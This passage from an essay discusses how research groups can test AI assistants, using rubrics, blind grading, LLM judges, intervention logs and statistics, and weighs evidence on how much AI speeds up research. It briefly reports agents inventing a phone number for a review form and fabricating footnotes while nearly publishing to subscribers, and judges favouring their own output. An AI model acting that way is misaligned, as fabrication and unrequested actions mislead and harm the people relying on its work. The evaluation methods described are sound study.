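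Failures on published tasks are still informative, because contamination can't explain them. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), the researcher Anson Ho had Claude Opus 4.5 write an article that he had already published. Its first draft had no graphs and left out some of the survey questions that the article was about. A success would have been harder to interpret, because the finished article was online and contamination could have explained the result.

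When only published work is available, the epidemiologist can change the data so that the published answer no longer matches it. Suppose her paper gave a rate ratio of 0.80, and removing one summer changes it to 0.86. An assistant that receives the shortened data and reports 0.80 has probably copied the number from the paper.

The choice of tasks also determines what the result means. Ho picked tasks he expected to be hard for AI. These tasks are useful for following progress, but they don't show what share of his work AI could do. To estimate that share, a group could list everything it did in the past six months and draw 20 tasks at random. The list should include dull jobs, such as reformatting a data file, because these may be the first worth delegating.

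### Writing the rubric first

The group should write the rubric before anyone sees an answer, because a fluent report can lead people to think that what it left out didn't matter. Each criterion should be specific enough that two graders would judge it the same way, such as "reports how many ambulance records the code matched to an income" rather than "sound analysis". The criterion "states how many runs or records gave no result, and why" would have caught Astra's mistake.

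It also helps to mark some criteria as essential, so that an output that misses any of them fails regardless of its score. The partial score is still worth recording, because it shows whether the next model has improved.

A fixed rubric can't anticipate every fault, and one based on earlier assistants' mistakes may miss new kinds. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) writes that AI is still well behind people in parts of many tasks, but that the gaps are harder to describe now that they are no longer simple errors or hallucinations. Graders should therefore also answer an open question, such as whether they would accept the work from a colleague and what they would change.

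### Blind grading, with human work in the pile

Some people grade work more harshly when they know that an AI did it, and others grade it more generously. Someone who isn't grading should therefore put all the outputs into the same template, remove names and file histories, and shuffle them.

The work being graded should include some by members of the group, done from the same instructions and, if possible, in a known number of hours. This provides a human baseline and tests the rubric. If work the group has already accepted scores 70%, either the pass mark of 100% is too high or some of the criteria are wrong.

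After grading, each grader can guess which outputs came from the assistant and give a reason. If 10 of 20 outputs came from the assistant, a grader guessing at random will get 15 or more right only about 2% of the time. The reasons help show whether the grades were biased. A grader who recognised the assistant by its faulty income adjustment was still judging the work, but one who recognised its phrasing may have been influenced by knowing who wrote it.

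### When a language model does the grading

Recent evidence gives little reason to trust an LLM judge with the rubric, even though grading by hand is slow. When Wu and colleagues had a judge compare the evidence in reports, it agreed with people 59% of the time, little better than chance. Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work, which is a particular problem for a test that includes human work.

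Judges can also score everything too generously, as the Stanford Agentic Reviewer did with the FARS papers. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) concludes that this tool "cannot be trusted in isolation", and supplements it with human inspection and with reviews that also take the code and other files into account.

Published scores don't always make clear who did the grading. OpenAI designed GDPval, a benchmark of realistic job tasks, to be graded by experts. But Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues point out in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* that people commonly report results from GDPval-AA, a version graded by an LLM.

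A group that wants to use an LLM judge can test it on work that people have already graded. Suppose a person and a judge each grade 40 outputs:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Person accepts | 10 | 2 |
| Person rejects | 10 | 18 |

They agree on 28 of the 40, or 70%. But the person accepts 30% of the outputs and the judge accepts 50%, so they would agree on half of them by chance (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.5). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

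κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.4

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. The most useful result for the epidemiologist is probably the one in the table's first column, that a person would have rejected half of the outputs the judge accepted.

To check whether style biases the judge, she can have it compare two reports in both orders, then rewrite one in a plainer style without changing its content and repeat the comparison. If the verdict changes, something other than the science is affecting it. Using a judge from another developer should reduce any bias towards the judge's own output, but that judge may miss the same errors as the assistant. In a study of four leading models from 2025, each from a different company, the correlation between any two models' errors was above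 0.8 in chemistry and physics.

I would limit the judge to criteria that amount to looking something up, such as whether the report gives a sample size.

### Logging every intervention

An assistant can appear to work alone when nobody counts the help it receives. Ho gave Claude about forty comments on its article over two rounds of feedback. If each comment took three minutes to think of and write, he spent two hours on them. The second draft had graphs and links, but it still contained so many errors that he would rather have started again.

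Kapoor and colleagues recommend stating in advance what help people may give the agent, then releasing and analysing the logs. They had an agent build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent succeeded, but along the way it lost track of where its login details were and invented a phone number for Apple's review form. One of these errors required a person to step in. A report stating only that the app was published would have left out both. From the logs, the researchers also found that building and submitting the app cost $25 of the roughly $1,000 total, and that nearly all the rest was spent on checking the app's status.

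The epidemiologist's log should record when she helped the agent, what she did and how long it took. It should also separate help with access, such as renewing an expired password, from help with the analysis, such as telling the agent that the income file uses capital letters. Both take up her time, but only help with the analysis should count against the agent's ability to do the task, because access problems have little to do with research ability. A trial run before the real test will reveal many of the password problems and blocked websites.

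She should also use test accounts. One agent made up the footnotes while copying Ho's article to Epoch's newsletter, and at one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have published the result to more than ten thousand subscribers.

### Why quiz scores are a poor substitute

Testing an assistant on your own tasks takes effort, but the science quiz scores that developers already publish can be higher than a model's scores on research questions. The Scientific Discovery Evaluation, a study from late 2025, compared the two kinds of test. Its benchmark has 1,125 questions in 43 real research scenarios from biology, chemistry, materials science and physics. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows LLMs still can't do real scientific research* reports that GPT-5 scored between 0.60 and 0.75 on these questions, depending on the field, compared with 0.86 on GPQA-Diamond, a quiz of difficult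 science questions.

The variation between scenarios matters more than the drop, which may only mean that the new questions are harder. GPT-5 scored 0.85 on planning how to make a molecule but 0.23 on working out a molecule's structure from NMR spectra, which show how its atoms respond to a magnetic field. If a project needed one answer of each kind and the errors were independent, GPT-5 would get both right about 20% of the time.

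The researchers also had models work through eight whole projects, and the results didn't match the models' scores on the questions. Models that had done well on questions about making molecules proposed routes that didn't work, while GPT-5 and two other models found the best metal compounds among millions of possibilities despite doing poorly on related questions. Today's models would score higher on all of these tests, but a research group would still learn more about an assistant by giving it one complete task than by asking it a page of questions about the group's field.

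### How much twenty tasks can show

Suppose the assistant produces acceptable work on 12 of the epidemiologist's 20 tasks. Her best estimate of its success rate p is 60%, but with n tasks the 95% interval (by Wilson's method, which works well for small samples) is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96. With p = 0.6 and n = 20, this gives about 39% to 78%. With 48 acceptable results in 80, the interval would be 49% to 70%, so four times the work roughly halves the uncertainty. Running each task four times doesn't have the same effect, because a model that fails a task once will often fail it again.

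Twenty tasks are also too few to tell two similar assistants apart. Suppose a second assistant gets 15 right. It passes four tasks the first one failed and fails one the first one passed. Only these five tasks distinguish the two. If the assistants were equally good, a split at least as uneven as four to one would occur 37.5% of the time.

### Whether the assistant saves time

A success rate of 60% may be excellent or useless, depending on how long the checking takes. If a person needs h hours to do a task, instructions take i hours, checking takes c hours and the person redoes every failed task from scratch, the expected time is

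i + c + (1 − p) × h

For an 8-hour task with half an hour of instructions, 2 hours of checking and a 40% chance of having to redo it, this is

0.5 + 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 5.7 hours

Delegating saves 2.3 hours on average. If checking takes 5 hours instead, the total is 8.7 hours, and she would save time by working alone. Delegating saves time on average only if p is greater than (i + c)/h. This threshold is 31% in the first case and 69% in the second.

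These thresholds show whether 20 tasks were enough. If checking takes 2 hours, the expected time is between 4.3 and 7.4 hours across the whole interval from 39% to 78%, so she can start delegating. If checking takes 5 hours, the expected time ranges from 7.3 to 10.4 hours, so she needs either more tasks or a faster way to check.

The formula assumes that checking catches every failure. Suppose the 2-hour check misses a quarter of them. Then she misses a serious error in 10% of all tasks and redoes only 30%. If each missed error later takes 40 hours to fix, for instance because she has to correct a paper, the expected time rises from 5.7 hours to 0.5 + 2 + 0.3 × 8 + 0.1 × 40 = 8.9 hours. Even a 5-hour check would take slightly less time overall, at 8.7 hours, if it caught every failure.

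## How much AI speeds up research, and why estimates differ

Saving two hours on an eight-hour task doesn't make research 25% faster, because research also involves waiting for data, for experiments and for other people. Published estimates of how much AI speeds up research measure at least four different things:

- time saved on a particular task
- the share of the work that an AI leads
- output per researcher, such as papers, experiments or lines of code
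- the rate of progress, meaning how quickly a field answers its questions or, in AI research, how quickly models improve

Suppose the epidemiologist measures bedroom temperatures every summer. Analysing the data and writing the paper used to take her until mid-January. With an agent, she finishes in early October and spends some of the saved time on a second paper about the same measurements.

| Quantity | Without AI | With AI |
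|---|---|---|
| Time to analyse and write up | 20 weeks | 5 weeks |
| Share of that work the agent leads | None | 80% |
| Papers per year | 1 | 2 |
| Summers of new measurements per year | 1 | 1 |

Her analysis is four times as fast and her output has doubled, but she still has to wait until June to test her next idea. Her research speeds up only if she uses the wait to design a better experiment, or finds existing data that let her test the idea sooner.

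Most experiments in AI research are code, so researchers can run them at any time of year, but they still have to wait for computing power and for people to decide what to run.

### Four figures from one company

Anthropic's figures from the second half of 2026 show how far apart the four quantities can be.

| Quantity | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved | About 12-fold | Informal reports from staff |
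| Share of work | 26% led by Claude | Ratings by Claude |
| Output | Over 45 times the code per engineer in 2024 | A count of code |
| Progress | About 1.9 times the earlier rate | An index of benchmark scores |

The first figure comes from Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. People are poor judges of their own speedup. In a 2025 experiment, Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on 246 tasks that 16 experienced programmers did in their own projects. The programmers took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster. Today's tools are much better, so the slowdown is out of date, but the misjudgment is still a reason to distrust surveys. When METR (2026) reviewed a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report, it concluded that the results provided little evidence about the overall risk. It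 cited the sample size, the framing of the questions and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers.

Counts of code are objective but hard to interpret. Anthropic reported that a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. A securities filing that Infobae reported in October put the figure at over 45 times for the third quarter. That is more than a fivefold rise in one quarter, and nobody has suggested that Anthropic's research productivity rose that much. A 2025 post on Redwood Research's blog guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code, since AI makes it easy to produce code of very little value.

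### How Anthropic measured Claude's share

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed tracking how much of AI research is done by AI. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes the method. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a tree with 378 narrow categories at the bottom. Claude then investigated how staff carry out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how automated it was.

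The ratings use an Epoch AI scale that runs from AL0, with no AI involved, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL4, the AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. By this method, Claude led about 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. It was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work and fully autonomous in none of it.

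Some of the jump from 1% to 26% may come from using a threshold. If Claude was already close to counting as the leader on many tasks in February, a modest improvement could have moved all of them past it. Claude also rated its own kind of work, and a person might have rated it differently.

Even an accurate estimate of the share of work Claude leads doesn't determine the speedup. If the tasks Claude leads used to take 26% of the staff's time and now take none, the whole job would be 1/0.74, or 1.35, times as fast. Any further gain would have to come from the tasks that took the other 74%, which people still lead.

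### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough outside attempt to measure progress itself. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time researchers working at the company between 12 August and 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models.

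METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It said a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR found that the score rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. The ratio fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR says this may be because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

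Estimates also depend on which models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that a single jump at Claude Mythos, with no lasting change in pace, could explain the data from public models alone. Including unreleased models makes that explanation much harder to defend.

Establishing how much of the change is due to AI is even harder. METR guesses about 80%, but calls this judgment substantially uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, but thinks other factors probably contributed to the first part of the acceleration in late 2025. Epoch AI found an earlier acceleration, in which the best score on its own index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. A new training method can therefore nearly double the pace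 of progress without AI doing much of the research.

Outsiders can't check the 80%, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The redactions cover key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks, and Anthropic said they were meant to withhold information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR also disclosed that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies, and that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

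Anthropic was more cautious in public, saying in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. The private version also said that the company might plausibly exceed two. Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of progress due to AI as a warning sign. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

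### What OpenAI's staff can hand over

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. The median researcher used more than $600 of model output a day. These figures measure how much AI the researchers use, not what they gain from it.

The number of experiments per active experimenter also reached a record high in August, but the company's computing power had grown significantly too. Several teams that held office hours to help researchers with broken experiments saw attendance fall, and one stopped holding them. High-level planning still made up a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote.

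In the same post, OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of having an "automated research intern" by September. It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It gives no success rate for such tasks and doesn't say which model met the goal. The human direction matters a lot, because more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI's next goal is to have an automated AI researcher, still under human supervision, by March 2028.

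On 18 November, OpenAI updated the measurements in a second post with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (2026), subtitled "The jagged frontier". According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but only a quarter of complex coding tasks on inference, the software that runs a trained model. A researcher who mainly watches training runs would therefore judge AI's usefulness very differently from one who mainly writes inference code.

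### Why Naam thinks the forecasts are wrong

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared these internal results, and similar ones from Google, with forecasts based on METR's time horizons, using an 80% success rate. For the same models, the horizon extrapolated from benchmarks was 33 times as long as the one OpenAI saw in its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. The original AI 2027 scenario, a well-known forecast of rapid automation, predicted horizons more than 100 times as long as those seen at either company.

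He also estimated the horizon of the best model available on 1 September at 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. This implies that OpenAI's agents reach 80% reliability only on tasks of about 12 minutes, and Google's only on tasks of about 9 minutes. The 33-fold comparison is fairer because it doesn't compare one company's agents with another company's best model.

The gap is smaller at lower reliability. If OpenAI's agents complete 46% of tasks that take two to four hours, their 50% horizon is probably around two hours. METR found 50% horizons of up to 27 hours, roughly 13 times as long.

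Several differences could explain this gap even if both measurements are right. METR's tasks have complete instructions and an automatic check, while a request from a colleague often depends on things neither person wrote down. METR also bases a task's length on how long it takes people new to the project, so the same task would count as shorter if the measure were how long it takes OpenAI's own researchers. Some internal tasks may also be impossible. Naam considers this objection, as well as the possibility that Anthropic is far ahead.

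Naam's stronger evidence is that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than either the benchmark extrapolation or AI 2027 predicted. A constant difference between newcomers and insiders wouldn't cause slower growth, but a change in the tasks could, because researchers tend to delegate harder work as agents improve, and OpenAI reports that its staff have done so. Grouping tasks by length removes only part of this effect, since a three-hour task in October may be messier than one in June. Naam is right that people shouldn't read benchmark horizons as the length of job they can hand over, but his data are less conclusive about how fast the underlying ability is growing.

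### Cotra's case that automation is near

Ajeya Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers far more than twofold. She works at METR but didn't take part in the Anthropic assessment or see the redacted evidence.

A model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it and on how efficiently the training method uses that power. Researchers improve only the method. Suppose a share c of past progress came from growth in training compute, and that this growth hasn't changed. To double overall progress, improvements in method must come faster by a factor of

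(2 − c) / (1 − c)

This is 2.5 if compute contributed a third of past progress and 3 if it contributed half, which matches the range Cotra considers reasonable.

Improving the method in turn takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra uses a simple economic model in which the two matter equally:

rate of improvement ∝ labour^½ × experiment compute^½

If experiment compute stays on its previous trend, tripling the rate of progress takes nine times as much labour. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra estimates that the necessary speedup is four to nine times. She then raises it to about ten, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner and each new improvement takes more work. This is close to the 12-fold speedup reported by Anthropic's staff. She adds that a tenfold speedup is as if each researcher lived through ten days for every day outside, so hiring ten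 times as many people wouldn't have the same effect.

The conclusion depends heavily on its inputs. With METR's lower ratio of 1.4, and compute contributing half of past progress, methods would improve only 1.8 times as fast, and the labour speedup would be about three. The conclusion also depends on the equal weights. If labour had an exponent of 0.3 instead of 0.5, tripling the rate would take a 39-fold labour speedup, which is hard to believe. The agreement with the staff's 12-fold estimate is reassuring, but the staff may misjudge the speedup as badly as the programmers in METR's experiment did.

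Cotra also claims that the speedup could compound, because faster researchers build better models, which speed up research further. She says a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, within a year. Mowshowitz quotes a similar extrapolation by Benjamin Todd from Anthropic's 26% figure, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly automates nearly all of it by the end of that year. Mowshowitz also notes that Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. That forecast was too low if METR's central estimate is right.

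### Kapoor and Narayanan's case for a longer road

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who helped run the shadow evaluations, make the opposing case in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. They accept that agents can speed up work with a clear measure of success, such as making a model run more efficiently. But they doubt that improving one such measure after another will lead to the broad self-improvement that AI companies aim for.

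They also expect new bottlenecks to appear once AI removes the current ones. Few people realised how much good reinforcement learning environments would matter until they proved useful, or how much electricity data centres would need until companies began spending hundreds of billions of dollars on them. Future bottlenecks might include data that only real-world experiments can supply, or computing power.

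Their central argument is Amdahl's law, which describes how much faster a whole job gets when only part of it speeds up. If AI makes a fraction f of the work s times as fast, then

overall speedup = 1 / [(1 − f) + f/s]

If AI makes half the work 100 times as fast, the whole job is only 1.98 times as fast. Even if that half took no time, the job would be only twice as fast. If AI speeds up 90% of the work 100-fold, the whole job is 9.2 times as fast.

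Kapoor and Narayanan published the essay in August, before METR's assessment, so it isn't a reply to Cotra. They acknowledge that their evidence is two papers, and that poor performance on open-ended research might not hold back the kind of progress AI companies need. Better training or scaffolds might also fix the agents' weaknesses.

### Where the two sides part

A doubled pace of research fits both arguments. It is an early point on a steepening curve in Cotra's account, but in Kapoor and Narayanan's it could be close to the most AI can speed up research until it can take over the remaining work.

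They differ most over whether that remaining work will limit the overall speedup. Cotra treats labour as one quantity that AI multiplies, so a gain in coding can make up for slow decisions elsewhere. Under Amdahl's law it can't, because each part of the work has to be done. METR's assessment has evidence for both views. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But METR found that AI couldn't make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

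Computing power is another point of dispute. Cotra's model includes it but assumes that labour can replace a good deal of it, for example by choosing experiments more carefully. OpenAI's September post suggests that its researchers have plenty of uses for spare capacity. When the company restricted work on its Astra model in August, the computing power for that class of model fell by 59% in a week, and other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. OpenAI expects computing power to become a more important limit as other bottlenecks shrink.

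The two sides also rely on different evidence. Cotra gives weight to the judgment of METR staff who saw non-public data. Kapoor and Narayanan rely on public logs of agents working alone on whole papers. But Anthropic's researchers make many of the decisions that those agents made badly, so AI may make researchers much faster even if it can't do research alone.

### More papers in other sciences

Evidence from the rest of science is mostly about output. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues analysed 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI in their research published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. But research that used AI covered a 4.6% narrower range of topics, and scientists engaged with one another's work 22%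 less.

The study counts older kinds of machine learning as AI, so it provides little evidence about chatbots or agents. Productive scientists may also adopt new tools sooner, which would make the difference in output larger than AI's effect. The narrowing is small but plausible, because AI is easiest to apply where large datasets already exist. In epidemiology, it might shift research toward cities that publish their ambulance records.

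Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of large language models*, come closer to measuring the effect of chatbots. They used the wording of about two million preprints to estimate when each author started writing with a language model, and compared authors' output before and after. Output rose by about a third on arXiv and by more than half on bioRxiv and SSRN. Authors may have started using a model because they had more to write up, so AI may not account for all of the increase.

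They also found that polished writing had become a misleading sign of quality. More complex prose was associated with a better chance of later publication in a journal or conference for papers written without a model, but a worse chance for papers written with one. Authors who used models cited newer and less well-known work, a more encouraging result on breadth than those of Hao and colleagues. Both findings can be true, because a scientist can read more widely while choosing the same topics as everyone else.

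Neither study is a controlled experiment, and neither measures whether scientists are answering questions sooner. Most of their data predate the agents of 2026, and the number of papers has kept growing since. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026), arXiv reported that monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026, and that its moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". On 1 October it limited each submitter to two papers a month, which it called a stopgap in response to AI.

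The cap of two papers a month would stop one person from quickly posting the output of a system like FARS, which wrote 166 papers in less than 18 days. Posting them all would take almost seven years. The cap would do much less to limit the increase from thousands of scientists who each submit one more paper a year than they used to. Times Higher Education reported that submissions rose again in October, to a record 42,152.
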